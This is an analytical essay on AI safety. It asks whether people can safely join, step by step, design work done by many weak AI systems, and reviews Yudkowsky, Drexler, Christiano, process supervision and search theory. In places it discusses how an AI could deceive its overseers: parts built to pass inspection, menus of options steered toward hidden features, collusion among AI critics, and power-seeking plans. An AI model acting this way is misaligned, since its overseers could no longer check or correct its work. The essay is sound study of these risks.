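# Human-led, step-by-step joining of AI-made design work: does it answer the objection that the coordinator must do the hard search?

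## The objection, and the reply that people can do the joining

In AI safety research, decomposition means splitting a large task into subtasks that people or machines can work on separately. Researchers are interested in it because they worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. An AGI able to design a world-changing technology by itself might also be able to kill the people running it, and researchers have no reliable way to ensure that it wouldn't try. Using many limited systems, each working on a small piece of the design, looks safer. Critics object that someone or something must still fit the pieces together, and that the hard and dangerous thinking then moves to that coordinator. One reply is that people could do the fitting themselves, through a long series of small decisions that they understand.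 The strength of this reply depends partly on the mathematics of search and partly on how quickly and how well people check work.

### Why a weak AI may not be enough

Even if one careful group built a harmless AI, other groups could still build a dangerous one, which is why anyone would need to divide up a world-changing task. The acute risk period is the time during which several actors can, or soon could, build an AI that destroys the world and nothing reliably stops them. *Acute Risk Period*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, also includes nuclear war in its definition, but the argument about decomposition needs only the narrower one. A pivotal act is an action large enough to end the period. This term has other definitions too, and the forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes one from the reference site Arbital, under which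 such an act makes "a large positive difference a billion years later".

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known case for pessimism in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of difficulties hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He argues that a very weak system is safe but useless, because a stronger system built by someone else will still destroy the world some months later. He concludes that the first groups to have AGI must use it for something drastic, which he calls a pivotal act. His stock example is burning all GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He does not recommend this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of the power that a pivotal act requires.

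In point 7 of the list, he claims that no "pivotal weak use" exists. This would be a task that an AI could do while being too weak to cause harm, and that would still prevent every other AGI from destroying the world a year later. He argues that people cannot carry out a pivotal act today because they face opponents of roughly their own ability. If they use an AI for one, it has to work out things they were not close to working out themselves, and he holds that no such system is weak enough to be safe.

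Points 28 to 30 concern checking. An AGI searches among options that people do not consider, so they cannot foresee what it will come up with (28). Its outputs act through the real world, which nobody understands well enough to work out the consequences from the output (29). A plan that people could not have made must rest on facts they did not know, so they cannot trace everything it will do (30). Yudkowsky concludes that no output of an AGI is both pivotal and "humanly checkable". Later in the MIRI essay he gives the example of an air conditioner in the thirteenth century. Even with a correct drawing, people of that time could not have seen why the air comes out cold, because the design uses physical regularities unknown to them. They could have run the machine and felt the air, but such a test reveals the effect one is looking for and is much less help with harmful effects that nobody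 has thought of.

Specialists disagree about these points. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of that team rated the whole list anonymously. Point 28 was among those they agreed with most, but they were divided on points 7 and 30. One objected to point 30, arguing that verifying an answer is easier than generating it. Another thought people could end the acute risk period by cooperating or using narrow AI, without any AI having dangerous capabilities. The team accepted that the period has to end somehow, but mostly rejected the idea that a small group would end it with one sudden move. Eight opinions can't settle who is right, but they show that the dispute is about how much power a sufficient plan needs and whether people could follow such a plan at their own speed.

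### How the hard search moves

Decomposition looks like a way around point 7. Even if no weak AI can perform a pivotal act, ten thousand weak AIs might each do a small part of one. A system that designs one bearing, without information about its purpose, has little opportunity to do harm, and an engineer can test the bearing. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of bounded services of this general kind, and Paul Christiano has proposed schemes in which AI assistants help a person work through the pieces of a hard question.

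A coordinator must still decide how to split the task and how to join the results. The coordinator may be a person, a committee, an AI or some mixture. Each decision about how parts fit together is an integration choice, such as where to put the interface between two parts, how much weight to trade for strength, or whether to accept a finished component.

An argument by the alignment researcher John Wentworth suggests why the coordinator may be the weak spot. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, reports it in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), a paraphrased and partly fictionalized version of a real conversation. The two imagine asking an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. Wentworth argues that the list of all possible plans is exponentially long and that most of them do not work. Most of those that work involve acquiring resources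 and power, because power is useful for almost anything. Most ways of acquiring power are hostile to human values, because those values are complex and a plan chosen only for its effectiveness is unlikely to respect them.

The objection applies whatever the oracle's goals are. Wentworth says the problem lies in the "actual raw difficulty of the search", and that people mistakenly locate it in the AI that decides or acts. Raemon considers having people read the plans and throw out the unfriendly ones. Readers might fail to recognize an unfriendly plan, and they would have to read a great many plans to find a good one.

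The same thought, applied to a divided task, yields the relocated-optimization objection. That name is only a description and not an established label. In steps:

1. A pivotal act needs a design that nobody can produce today. Nearly all possible designs fail, so whoever finds a working one must rule out an enormous number of others.
2. Cutting the task into parts does not shrink the set of possible designs or raise the share of them that works.
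3. Most parts are good or bad only in relation to other parts. To write the brief for one part, someone must already know a good deal about the rest.
4. The coordinator writes the briefs and decides which results to accept. The easier the subtasks are, the more of the ruling-out the coordinator must have done beforehand.
5. If the subtasks are easy enough for harmless systems, the coordinator therefore does most of the hard search.
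6. A coordinator able to do that is about as powerful as the undivided AI that everyone hoped to avoid, and about as dangerous. A weaker coordinator ends up with a heap of well-made parts that do not work together.

Nate Soares of MIRI raised a similar dilemma for Drexler's proposal in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He wrote that either the separate services fail to capture the heart of intelligence and are irrelevant, or one of them contains enough AGI to bring back the whole alignment problem. A smaller version of the objection came up in response to Gregory's *Suggestion for safe AI structure (Curated Transparent Decisions)* (2023), which proposed an AI that writes out its reasoning as a graph and a further system that prunes every node not aligned with human interests. A commenter answered that "almost the entirety of the problem passes down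 to specifying that component". This complaint is about the checker rather than the coordinator, but it also applies to people who join parts, because they have to judge those parts too.

Two of the six steps are more open to doubt than the others. Step 3 is a claim about engineering, and how far it holds depends on coupling, the degree to which the best choice for one part depends on the choices made for others. With little coupling, a brief takes little work to write and the coordinator's job is easy. Step 6 is the inference from "powerful at this search" to "dangerous", and Yudkowsky has allowed an exception to it. In a written debate in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who is more hopeful about limited systems, Yudkowsky said that an AI for proving theorems would need an outer framework to "supply the direction of search". He thought such a framework might be powerful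 enough without being reflective, that is, without reasoning about itself. He would make this his first line of research if a machine-readable proof could save the world, but he knew of no pivotal act made only of proofs. He answered the general suggestion of using weakened intelligence by saying that he could build "a very safe rock" if a rock could save the world.

Ngo pointed to the same gap in the comments under Raemon's post. He took Wentworth's argument and replaced "cure cancer" with nine other tasks. They ranged from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy, and included writing a Shakespeare-level poem, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture about prime numbers), building a billion-dollar company, taking over the USA and solving the alignment problem. The argument plainly fails for chess, since chess programs search and evaluate a vast number of positions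 and threaten nobody. Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, and he was willing to concede that it holds for taking over the galaxy. Since the argument has the same structure for every task, he asked what makes curing cancer one of the dangerous ones.

Commenters offered partial answers. One suggested that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world, which would make the Riemann hypothesis a safe task and the billion-dollar company a dangerous one. The next commenter asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Another pointed out that programmers can describe the whole space a chess program searches, and so can keep the program inside it. Ngo focused on the first AI able to do a given task. A strongly goal-directed AI might do the task better, but that does not show that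 the first AI to do it well enough must be strongly goal-directed.

I think of this exchange as damaging one part of the objection only.

 

A large search space is not enough to make a task dangerous, since chess has an enormous one and is not dangerous. Some other feature of the task must also matter. Machine design falls awkwardly between the examples, because engineers can write down much of the space they search (dimensions, materials, tolerances) but not the world in which the finished machine has to operate.

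### What the reply claims

Someone defending decomposition can accept the first two steps of the objection, that there is an enormous amount to rule out and that dividing the work does not reduce it. But the defender denies that one powerful mind has to do it all. People can do it a little at a time, choosing among a few options at each point and testing before they continue. When they need help seeing ahead, they can use a weak planner, an AI that proposes or makes short-range plans and is too limited to be dangerous by itself. The hard search is then spread over many people and months, and no single participant could have done it alone.

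This reply combines several proposals. Soares comes closest to stating it plainly in a paraphrase of Drexler, whom he understands to be suggesting that people deploying narrow AIs might end the acute risk period before an AGI can. Soares answers that the undivided systems would be able to do so first.

Suppose that some machine would end the acute risk period, and that designing it requires 10,000 integration choices (an invented number) with two options each. There are then 2^10,000 possible designs, a number with more than 3,000 digits, and nobody can search through them all. But a person who can tell at each choice which option is better, given the choices already made, needs only 10,000 comparisons. This reduction depends entirely on the person's ability to judge the options. A critic will say that knowing which option is better for the finished machine already amounts to knowing the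 answer, so the person still has to do the hard search. The defender has to show that people can get this knowledge locally, from calculation and tests on the parts at hand.

Point 7 also leaves the defender to explain why people who can make all 10,000 choices have not already built the machine. The best available answer is that they lack labour. If each choice rests on a year of one engineer's work on the parts concerned, the design takes 10,000 person-years. No small group has that much labour, but a large number of limited AIs might supply it quickly. On this view, the AIs supply the labour and people direct it. The answer fails if people instead lack an idea that none of them would recognize as the right one when they saw it.

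The reply depends on three conditions.

**Each choice is checkable.** A choice is checkable if the person deciding can judge its relevant consequences with the time and tests available. If people judge 99 percent of 10,000 choices correctly, they make about 100 mistakes. If they judge 99.99 percent correctly, they make one mistake on average and have about a 37 percent chance of making none, assuming mistakes are independent. Later tests will catch some mistakes, so what matters is how many get past them. A misaligned AI makes that number harder to estimate, because its errors need not be random and it might supply a part designed to pass inspection. Yudkowsky writes in the MIRI essay that a person could not be sure of seeing through even an unaligned human of equal intelligence who was trying to deceive them.

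**The reply assumes that a path of checkable choices reaches the goal.** Every chooser has a foresight limit, which is how many steps ahead they can predict a choice's effect on the whole design. A series of choices that each look like improvements can end in a design that doesn't work and that no single change improves. Strong coupling makes such dead ends more likely. A planner with more foresight could avoid them, but the more foresight it has, the less clearly it is a weak planner.

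**The path is short enough.** Human throughput is the number of integration choices that people can make properly per unit of time. At 50 a day, 10,000 choices take 200 working days. This estimate leaves out rework, the choices that people must make again because a later choice invalidated them. It also leaves out serial depth, the length of the longest chain of choices in which each must wait for the one before. If every choice takes a day, and the longest chain has 100 choices, the work takes at least 100 days, however many people take part. If all 10,000 choices form one chain, it takes more than 27 years.

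Meeting one of these conditions can make another harder to meet. If a choice is too hard to check, the natural remedy is to break it into smaller ones. But if each of the 10,000 choices becomes five, people face 50,000 choices, along with new interfaces between the pieces.

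## What the proposals ask people and weak planners to do

How many choices people face depends on who splits the task and how much sorting is done before a decision reaches them. The published proposals closest to human-led joining differ on both. In some, people choose from a short list of finished options, while in others, people or AI imitations of people do the thinking in small pieces.

### Services that offer people a menu

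Drexler describes how Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), his collection of bounded services, would do engineering design. A conversational interface turns the client's words and sketches into a rough concept. Another layer turns the concept into a formal specification and refines the objectives and constraints as the work goes on. The core of the system then works by generate-and-test, writing candidate designs, simulating them, scoring them and trying again. A shared library keeps designs for reuse. Candidates that survive AI-supported screening and comparison with rival designs may go into use. Drexler remarks that human engineers already organize design in the same general way.

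In this arrangement, people state the purpose and choose among the results. The core makes nearly all the integration choices because it works on whole candidate designs. It is not a weak planner, since Drexler is writing about "superintelligent-level" systems, which are far more capable than people. CAIS therefore accepts that some machine does the hard search (step 5 of the relocated-optimization objection) but denies that this makes the machine dangerous (step 6).

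Part of Drexler's case is that no component has the job of improving itself or of steering the world at large, and that developers will remove off-task activity because it wastes resources. He also argues that developers who score an adviser on actual results reward it for making the client more likely to take an action, for instance by hiding a risk. If they score it only on the expected value of the result if the client takes the action, it gains nothing by persuading anyone. Such an adviser can present several options with their projected costs, benefits and risks, and let the client choose. But Drexler adds that the result then depends entirely on the quality of the options and of their assessment, and a client who could not have produced the design may be unable to judge either. He also expects competition to favour advisers with seductive advice, and he warns that systems which give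 people what they think they want can still do great harm.

Drexler thinks senior decision makers will keep strategic choices for themselves, since a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. If time is short, they can skim the options and choose by instinct. People would still set the purpose, but they would do little of the search. In the invented example of 10,000 two-way choices, someone who picks one of eight suggested designs makes the equivalent of three of those choices, and the system that suggested the designs makes the other 9,997.

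Drexler's fullest example is biomedical research. It responds to Soares's warning that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources, spread robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, or kidnap test subjects. Drexler replies that it is hard to see why developers would train one system on the whole task. Research already consists of very different jobs, such as developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems, allocating money and reviewing competing proposals. Separate AI systems could gradually take over these technical and managerial jobs. People would still closely oversee spending, experiments on living subjects and clinical use, where law and ethics often require it already. AI tools would describe each research proposal in terms of its likely consequences for people, and models that predict human concerns would pick out the proposals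 that need the overseers' limited attention.

The example doesn't settle who splits the task. Robin Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), an economist's response to the report, quotes a review by Peter McCluskey, who takes Drexler to want people to do it. With a lot of AI help, they would break "cure cancer" into narrower goals and reject any that were too hard to evaluate. McCluskey guesses that the checking would delay cures by between hours and months. He had found no realistic case in which such a delay would strongly tempt people to use a single agent instead, but he called the cancer example "close enough to be unsettling". On rereading the report, he leaned towards a different interpretation, in which senior decision makers have a planning service strong enough to write plans with dangerously broad goals, and they restrict who can use it. The coordinator is then an AI whose use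 people control, whereas in the first reading people coordinate the work themselves and their checking delays the cures. Drexler's willingness to automate managerial work fits the planning service rather better.

Another critic quoted by Hanson argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. This critic expected combining them to require "a broad understanding of the world". Hanson was more sympathetic to Drexler. He compared the fear of one giant AI with the old prediction that capitalist firms would merge into a few huge ones, and noted that beginners often overestimate how easy it is to write large unstructured software. On Hanson's account, firms tend to buy things from outside unless they need to coordinate them tightly with their core decisions. That is decent evidence that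 a lot of work can be divided, but weaker evidence about a tightly coupled machine, because firms keep work inside when it needs tight coordination.

### Open agencies and Soares's dilemma

In a later essay Drexler reworked the idea for language models and called it the open agency model. People prompt generative models with a goal and perhaps a budget or a sketch of the kind of plan they want. The models write many different plans, most of which are discarded. Separate AI critics compare and evaluate the plans, and people choose with the critics' help. A poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. Various agents then carry out the chosen plan in increments, each with its own schedule and budget, while independent monitors supply the evidence for revising it. Drexler has in mind long jobs that already need several skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug.

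The increments are the part closest to human-led joining. If each one can do only a little damage, AI that usually does roughly what people intend may be good enough, because the team can notice a bad step and change course. This approach suits design work quite well, since a wrong dimension does almost no harm until someone makes the part. It may be much less suitable for using the finished machine to end the acute risk period, because a drastic action might have to happen all at once.

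Soares poses a choice between services too weak to matter and a service with enough AGI in it to be dangerous. Drexler denies that dividing a task means using weak systems. The model describes roles, he writes, and "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of them. He expects safety to come from keeping the roles apart, since a harmful plan would have to get past critics with no stake in it. He argued in his earlier report that deceptive collusion between such systems needs peculiar and fragile conditions.

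This reply to Soares accepts that the services are strong but disputes that they are unmanageable. Its success depends on how independent the critics are, and copies of one model might share blind spots even if they never collude. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't directly support the hope for weak planners, because Drexler doesn't ask the planners to be weak.

David Dalrymple accepted strong services even more openly. Writing as davidad in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he proposed a version that relies on formal methods. *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency* describes one stage that learns a model of the world and collects people's judgments of how desirable various possible futures are, and another that plans against that model. When Soares's dilemma came up in the discussion, Dalrymple said that the service with enough AGI in it would be the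 planner. Formal specifications would direct it toward the objective, and model-checking, a mathematical test of whether a plan meets its specification within the world model, would catch plans that fail.

People would have to be satisfied that the world model and the specification were right, but they would no longer have to follow the design itself. Dalrymple expected unaided people to find even the world model hard to build, though he thought the modelling stage would mostly consolidate existing science. He said that engineering would happen in the planner, where the work needs ingenuity much faster than human ingenuity. He wants to divide the task and still doubts that people could find the design at their own pace, which is awkward for human-led joining.

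A commenter in the same discussion thought the central problem was instead to build a system that gains understanding people lack, in whatever fields an impressive task requires, without killing them. But the commenter also said it was debatable how much new understanding is needed to end the acute risk period. Humanity already gains understanding in this way, only too slowly. In March 2024 davidad added a note saying that his later programme, Safeguarded AI, had made the draft largely out of date, though he still considered the programme an open agency architecture.

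In his recent essays, *AI Prospects*, Drexler maintains his earlier position. He argues that people expect AI to have its own drives because every intelligence they know evolved, and evolution required survival. A sympathetic reader has pointed out that he says too little about when people would want agents anyway. Competition between groups in the acute risk period might well be one such case.

### A tree of short-lived workers

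Christiano's iterated amplification divides a task so that no single planner gets all of it. In the amplification step, a person takes a question that is too big to answer directly, splits it into smaller questions, gives them to several copies of an AI assistant, and combines the answers. In the distillation step, engineers train a new assistant to produce by itself the answers that the person and the old assistants produced together. They then repeat both steps with the new assistant in place of the old one.

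HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealized version. A person answers a question with help from copies of the same person, each of whom can consult further copies. To design a machine, the person at the top might ask separately about the frame, the drive and the controls. Whoever gets the drive question divides it again, and each level combines the answers it receives and passes the result up. Every worker above the bottom level is therefore a coordinator who decides how to split one question and whether the answers fit together. If each worker asks ten questions, the fourth level below the top has 10,000 workers, but the longest wait is only for questions to pass down four levels and answers to come back up. This makes HCH attractive for an urgent project, provided that people on different branches don't need to know each other's answers.

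In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long criticism, and Christiano added replies. In Yudkowsky's version of the scheme, workers each live for a single day and pass messages around, and nobody has a picture of the whole. The training method imposed the one-day limit, because nobody could collect enough examples of people working for a month. Yudkowsky compared the result to Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. He argued that if the system can understand something that no worker understands, the workers' good intentions don't carry over to the system, because they can apply those intentions only to what they understand.

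Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives, which measure how the slope of a function changes. He considered workers who start the day knowing arithmetic and have learned algebra by the evening. He could not see how any number of them, working one after another, would invent the method unless they were carrying out by hand the steps of an AGI program that none of them understood. The dangerous system would then be the program, with the workers serving as its hardware. He doubted that a system of people with an IQ of 90, living for one day each, would even invent the wheel.

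Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole, and that well-meaning workers could end up running a harmful optimization process, in which case the scheme would have gained nothing. But he thought a system becomes misaligned only if some particular optimization pressure makes it so. His plan was to start with weak agents that contain no such pressure, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding the pressure, and repeat. He thought that enough people, even with very little time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers. He saw the disagreement as being about whether cognitive work can be decomposed, and he hoped to settle it by testing simple tasks on which the two of them expected different results.

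Part of Yudkowsky's criticism doesn't apply to human-led joining, because real engineers can study calculus for years, remember last month's decisions and ask colleagues why a part was designed a certain way. Yudkowsky allowed that a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, though it might still go wrong as a civilization. The criticism still applies where a design depends on an idea that nobody in the project understands. People who approve every local step would then be in much the same position as the man in the room.

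The exchange also raised a difficulty about checking that applies to machine parts as much as to answers. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to show that its maker optimized it only for that and did not also make it send phone signals by switching the computer's memory on and off in a certain pattern. Christiano proposed using a more capable overseer with access to the weaker system's workings, together with separate methods for preventing rare disasters. He regarded both as hard unsolved problems, and said that a proof that either was impossible would largely convince him that his approach was doomed. In iterated amplification, the more capable overseer is supposed to come from the previous round. A project of people and weak planners has no such source, so it must rely on tests, on the engineers' understanding of the part, and on giving the part's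 designer too little information to know what harm would be useful.

Yudkowsky and Christiano were closer on speed than one might expect. Yudkowsky said he could accept something like a 20-fold slowdown but not a millionfold one, because rival projects would win. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost certainly fatal. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky about dividing the work, but he would accept less slowdown from it. A project that waits for people at each integration choice could easily be more than ten times slower than one that doesn't.

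### Judging each step by its reasons

Under process supervision, people judge each step of the work by whether it is the right thing to do given the reasons for it. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, contrasts this with outcome supervision, in which developers adjust a system according to how good its final results are. Their engineering example is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers trusted before its deployment because they understood its plan and modules well, although they had never watched a telescope like it succeed. Anyone joining the parts of a pivotal machine would be in a similar position, since the first full trial may be the only one.

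The method needs long tasks to break into short ones that make sense on their own, so that people can demonstrate the short tasks or give feedback on them. Either the system's designer does the splitting or, for larger tasks, the system does it as it goes along, because "task decomposition is another subtask, after all." Splitting is indeed a subtask, and the coordinator poses no special problem if a supervisor can judge each split on its merits. But if a good split depends on knowing what the finished design will look like, judging the split may be the hardest short task of all.

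Ought acknowledges that, by any single measure, a team can almost always do better by training all the components together for the best overall score. The components then no longer have separate meanings. MuZero, a game-playing system, has a component that looks like a model of the game's rules, but because all the components were trained together, this one need not represent the rules in a form people could read. An engineering team could unintentionally create the same problem. If it let an optimizer tune the interfaces along with the components, performance might rise by a few percent, but nobody could then say what a given interface was for. Ought also describes a compromise in which people approve several actions that look equally good in advance and a black-box predictor picks among them. This saves effort, but the supervisors can't judge whatever distinguishes those actions. CAIS lies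 between the extremes on Ought's scale because its services have clear roles but developers train each one on outcomes.

Some evidence suggests that step-level judgement works where steps have clear standards. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported that a model trained on judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions was much more reliable at scoring solutions than one trained on final answers. OpenAI did not know how far the result would apply beyond mathematics. A step in a proof is valid or invalid regardless of what comes later, but an integration choice can meet every local standard and still rule out the only workable gearbox.

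Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* is the most detailed criticism. It is mainly about Holden Karnofsky's version, in which the AI alternates between thinking in isolation and printing out a proposed next step. Auditors rate how much they like each step in a random sample of the printouts, and their ratings train the AI. No training signal passes through real-world events, so the success of a grab for money or influence never earns the AI a reward. In notes from 2025, Byrnes added that the idea is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

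Byrnes accepts that the method solves this narrow problem, but his remaining concerns repeat Soares's dilemma at the scale of a single step. The AI might think in isolation for five hours with nobody observing. If it is good enough at planning to be useful, it might form its own goals during that time and print a step that serves them. If the thinking is brief and simple, Byrnes stops worrying about this but doubts that the AI can accomplish much.

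Byrnes's objection about capability bears more directly on people's ability to choose among proposals. Suppose the AI is designing an airplane and proposes an email to the bolt supplier asking at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. The auditor can't tell whether the question is useful or a waste of time without knowing the state of the design and a fair amount of metallurgy. And the AI has learned only to make its next step look good in an audit, not to get the airplane built. According to Byrnes, the auditor must be able to pick the one proposal that moves the project forward out of 1,000 or 1,000,000 similar-looking ones, not just confirm that it is good, and might have to redo much of the project to do so. The method also rules out steps taken for reasons people can't follow. Byrnes cites move 37 in one of the matches played by AlphaGo, the Go program, a strong move of a kind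 that human teachers would have punished. He concludes that the method greatly reduces capability, though he worries that his complaints have good answers he didn't look for hard enough.

One answer is that the auditor's burden depends on what the planner proposes. A planner that has learned from the work of real engineers will mostly suggest what engineers would do, even if it has no goal concerning the airplane. The person choosing then has to sort through a handful of sensible suggestions rather than a million look-alikes. People who lead the joining from the start also have context that a visiting auditor lacks, but only because they were present for the earlier choices. Being present takes time and limits how many branches one person can follow. A human-led project would also have to do without moves like move 37 unless a test could show their value, which is a real loss if the machine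 depends on one.

The proposals leave the hard search in different places:

| Proposal | Who splits the task | Who chooses | Where most of the hard search ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI Services | People or a planning service, depending on the reading | People, from a menu | In the generate-and-test core, which may be far more capable than people |
| Open agency model | Mostly the models that write the plans | People, with AI critics | In the plan-writing models and the critics |
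| Open agency architecture | The planner, within a world model that people accept | A formal check against the specification | In the planner |
| Iterated amplification | Each worker, for one question | Each worker, for one question | Across the whole tree, possibly in a form no worker understands |
| Process supervision | The system's designer or the system itself | Human supervisors, step by step | Between proposer and supervisor; a weaker proposer leaves more to the supervisor |

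## Theory: what limited foresight costs a step-by-step search

### How much of the selecting people do

A person who picks from a menu does part of the search, and how much they do can be measured in bits. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) ranks all possible outcomes by preference and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one achieved. Optimization power in bits is the base-two logarithm of one over that fraction, so each bit represents one halving of the possibilities. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example with eight outcomes. Getting the second best counts as two bits, because two of the eight are at least that good, and by the same rule getting the best counts as three.

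Someone who picks one of 8 options therefore supplies at most 3 bits, and 10,000 such choices supply at most 30,000. Even if only one of the 2^10,000 designs in the earlier example works, finding it takes only 10,000 bits. People's choices could in principle supply three times as many bits as the task needs, so the number of choices alone doesn't rule out human-led joining.

Suppose an AI draws each set of 8 options from a million candidates. That narrows the field by a factor of 125,000, or about 17 bits, while the person choosing one of the 8 adds at most 3 bits. Over 10,000 steps, the AI supplies about 170,000 bits and the people at most 30,000. The AI has far more opportunity to steer the design than the people in charge, but the count doesn't show whether it does so, or in which direction.

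That depends on what the million candidates were. *How to measure optimisation power* raises the question of what "a million random tries" means, and the answer affects who seems to be in control. If the candidates are random arrangements of metal, perhaps 999 in 1,000 don't fit together. Ruling those out uses 10 of the 17 bits and requires no opinion about what the machine is for. If the candidates are all designs that a competent engineer might propose, the 17 bits reflect some preference among sensible designs, and people have good reason to ask what that preference is.

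Bits don't measure quality either, only how rare a candidate is. In the blog post *The power of selection*, tsvibt (2022) calculates that the best of n random samples has about a 63 percent chance of being as rare as one in n. The best of a million is thus roughly a one-in-a-million candidate, but how good it is depends on how much candidates vary. If their quality follows a bell curve, a one-in-a-million candidate is about 4.8 standard deviations above the average and a one-in-a-billion candidate about 6, so ten more bits add only about 1.2 standard deviations. If a few candidates are vastly better than the rest, ten more bits might add much more.

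The people's 30,000 bits are an upper limit, since someone could make the same number of choices by rolling a die and improve nothing. Touchette and Lloyd prove a related result about control devices in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. The controller can always leave the switch at 0 if it can detect the starting position, but otherwise it can't make the final position any more predictable. In general, each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than it could have removed without that information. The theorem concerns physical systems, but a similar point applies to people comparing designs. If two designs are equally likely to be the better one, and an engineer picks correctly 90 percent of the time, each comparison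 yields only about 0.53 bits of information.

A few bits can still matter a great deal. Whoever knows a strong password of fifty bits controls everything it protects. A person's one-bit decision to approve a machine or stop the project can likewise matter more than thousands of bits of detail, if the person knows enough to decide well.

### Who makes the menu

A menu gives people no control over anything that all its options share. Suppose that 1,000 of the million candidates have a feature that the AI favours and that people would reject if they understood it. If the AI offers the best 8 of those 1,000, people get the feature whichever option they choose. Selecting for it uses 10 of the AI's 17 bits and leaves only 7 for quality, so this menu is probably worse than an honest one. People might notice if they could compare it with a menu from an unrelated system, but with only one supplier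 they may not know what a good menu looks like.

A menu can also go wrong when the AI has no hidden goal and simply looks for whatever people will approve. turntrout, another alignment writer, gives the example of planning a day with his brother. He could think of five plans and choose the one that sounds most fun, or he could devote his life to finding the plan he would rate as most fun. Errors in his ratings do little harm among five plans, but an unlimited search for high ratings will tend to find plans he has overrated. The same happens with machine parts. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 has a flaw that engineers mistake for a strength. Eight random candidates will include a flawed one less than 0.1 percent of the time, while a million will include about 100. An AI that ranks the million by expected approval could fill the whole menu with flawed ones.

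One remedy is to make the AI less selective by using a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction of ordinary proposals. If it picks from the top tenth, no proposal becomes more than ten times as likely as it was before. If one ordinary proposal in a million is disastrous, 10,000 menus of 8 proposals would then contain on average at most 0.8 disastrous ones. The AI would supply about 3.3 bits of selection per step, roughly as much as the person does. But the project would miss any design that only a wider search can find, and it would need a trustworthy supply of ordinary proposals, such as the past work of engineers.

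### A trap with two parts

Even when options are described honestly, they are no use to people who can't tell which one leads to a better machine. For example, a machine might consist of a motor and a battery, each available in an old and a new version. It scores 5 with both old parts and 9 with both new parts, but only 3 with one of each, because the old and new parts run at different voltages. Someone who starts with the old parts, changes one at a time and accepts only improvements will never get past 5, even if they judge every change correctly, because replacing either part alone makes the machine worse.

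Looking two steps ahead would solve this case, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly with each added step. With 8 options at each of 5 steps, there are 8^5 = 32,768 sequences to judge, and with 10 steps there are more than a billion. At 50 judgements a day, 32,768 would take 655 working days. Chess programs reduce such numbers by dropping unpromising lines early. If people kept only the three best options at each step, they would have 243 sequences to judge. But anyone who measures promise by the current score will drop the sequences that pass through a score of 3.

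People could also change two parts at once, if they knew which two. A machine with 10,000 parts has about 50 million pairs of parts and 167 billion sets of three, but an engineer who knows that motors and batteries must match can ignore nearly all of them. Such knowledge can replace much of the foresight, and a weak planner could supply it by proposing the new motor and the new battery as a package. People then build the pair, measure a 9 and accept it without following the planner's reasoning. This is a good way out of the trap as long as packages stay small. A package of 500 changes is practically a design of its own, and a planner that can find it is doing the hard search again.

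Working step by step has a clear advantage over planning everything in advance, because people need to think only about the results that occur. A commenter under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* pointed out that a complete plan for a research project must include a response to every possible result of every experiment, so it soon becomes too large to write down. An AI asked for such a plan could at best propose that some reasoner deal with the results as they arrive, or suggest one next action that nobody can interpret. The commenter concluded that people would still have to align the reasoner, or the AI that suggests the actions. In human-led joining, people do this reasoning themselves, although they still have to recognize a good next step.

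### How often a step-by-step search gets stuck

The two-part trap would matter little if such traps were rare. Stuart Kauffman's NK model, developed to study evolution, can be used to calculate how common they are. A design has N parts, each in one of two versions. Each part's contribution to the score depends on its own version and the versions of K other parts. The model draws this contribution at random for every combination of those versions, and the design's score is the average of its parts' contributions. A local optimum is a design that no single change improves, like the machine with the old motor and the old battery. Altenberg (1996), in *NK Fitness Landscapes*, describes the resulting landscapes of scores as "tunably 'rugged'" because raising K produces more local optima, or peaks.

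If K is 0, each part has a better version regardless of the rest, so there is one peak, and changing one part at a time reaches it in at most N changes. At the other extreme, K is N − 1, and each part's contribution depends on all the others. Changing any part redraws every contribution, so the new score is unrelated to the old one. A design is a peak, or local optimum, if it scores higher than its N neighbours, the designs that differ from it in one part. Because these N + 1 scores are unrelated, each design has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being a local optimum. There are 2^N designs, so the expected number of local optima is 2^N/(N + 1), which is about 93 for 10 parts, 50,000 for 20 parts and 10^28 for 100 parts.

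At full coupling, the search also gets stuck early. The typical number of improvements before it stops grows only with the logarithm of the number of parts, so even with 10,000 parts it would stop after about ten. The peaks it finds are usually mediocre because the parts have conflicting requirements.

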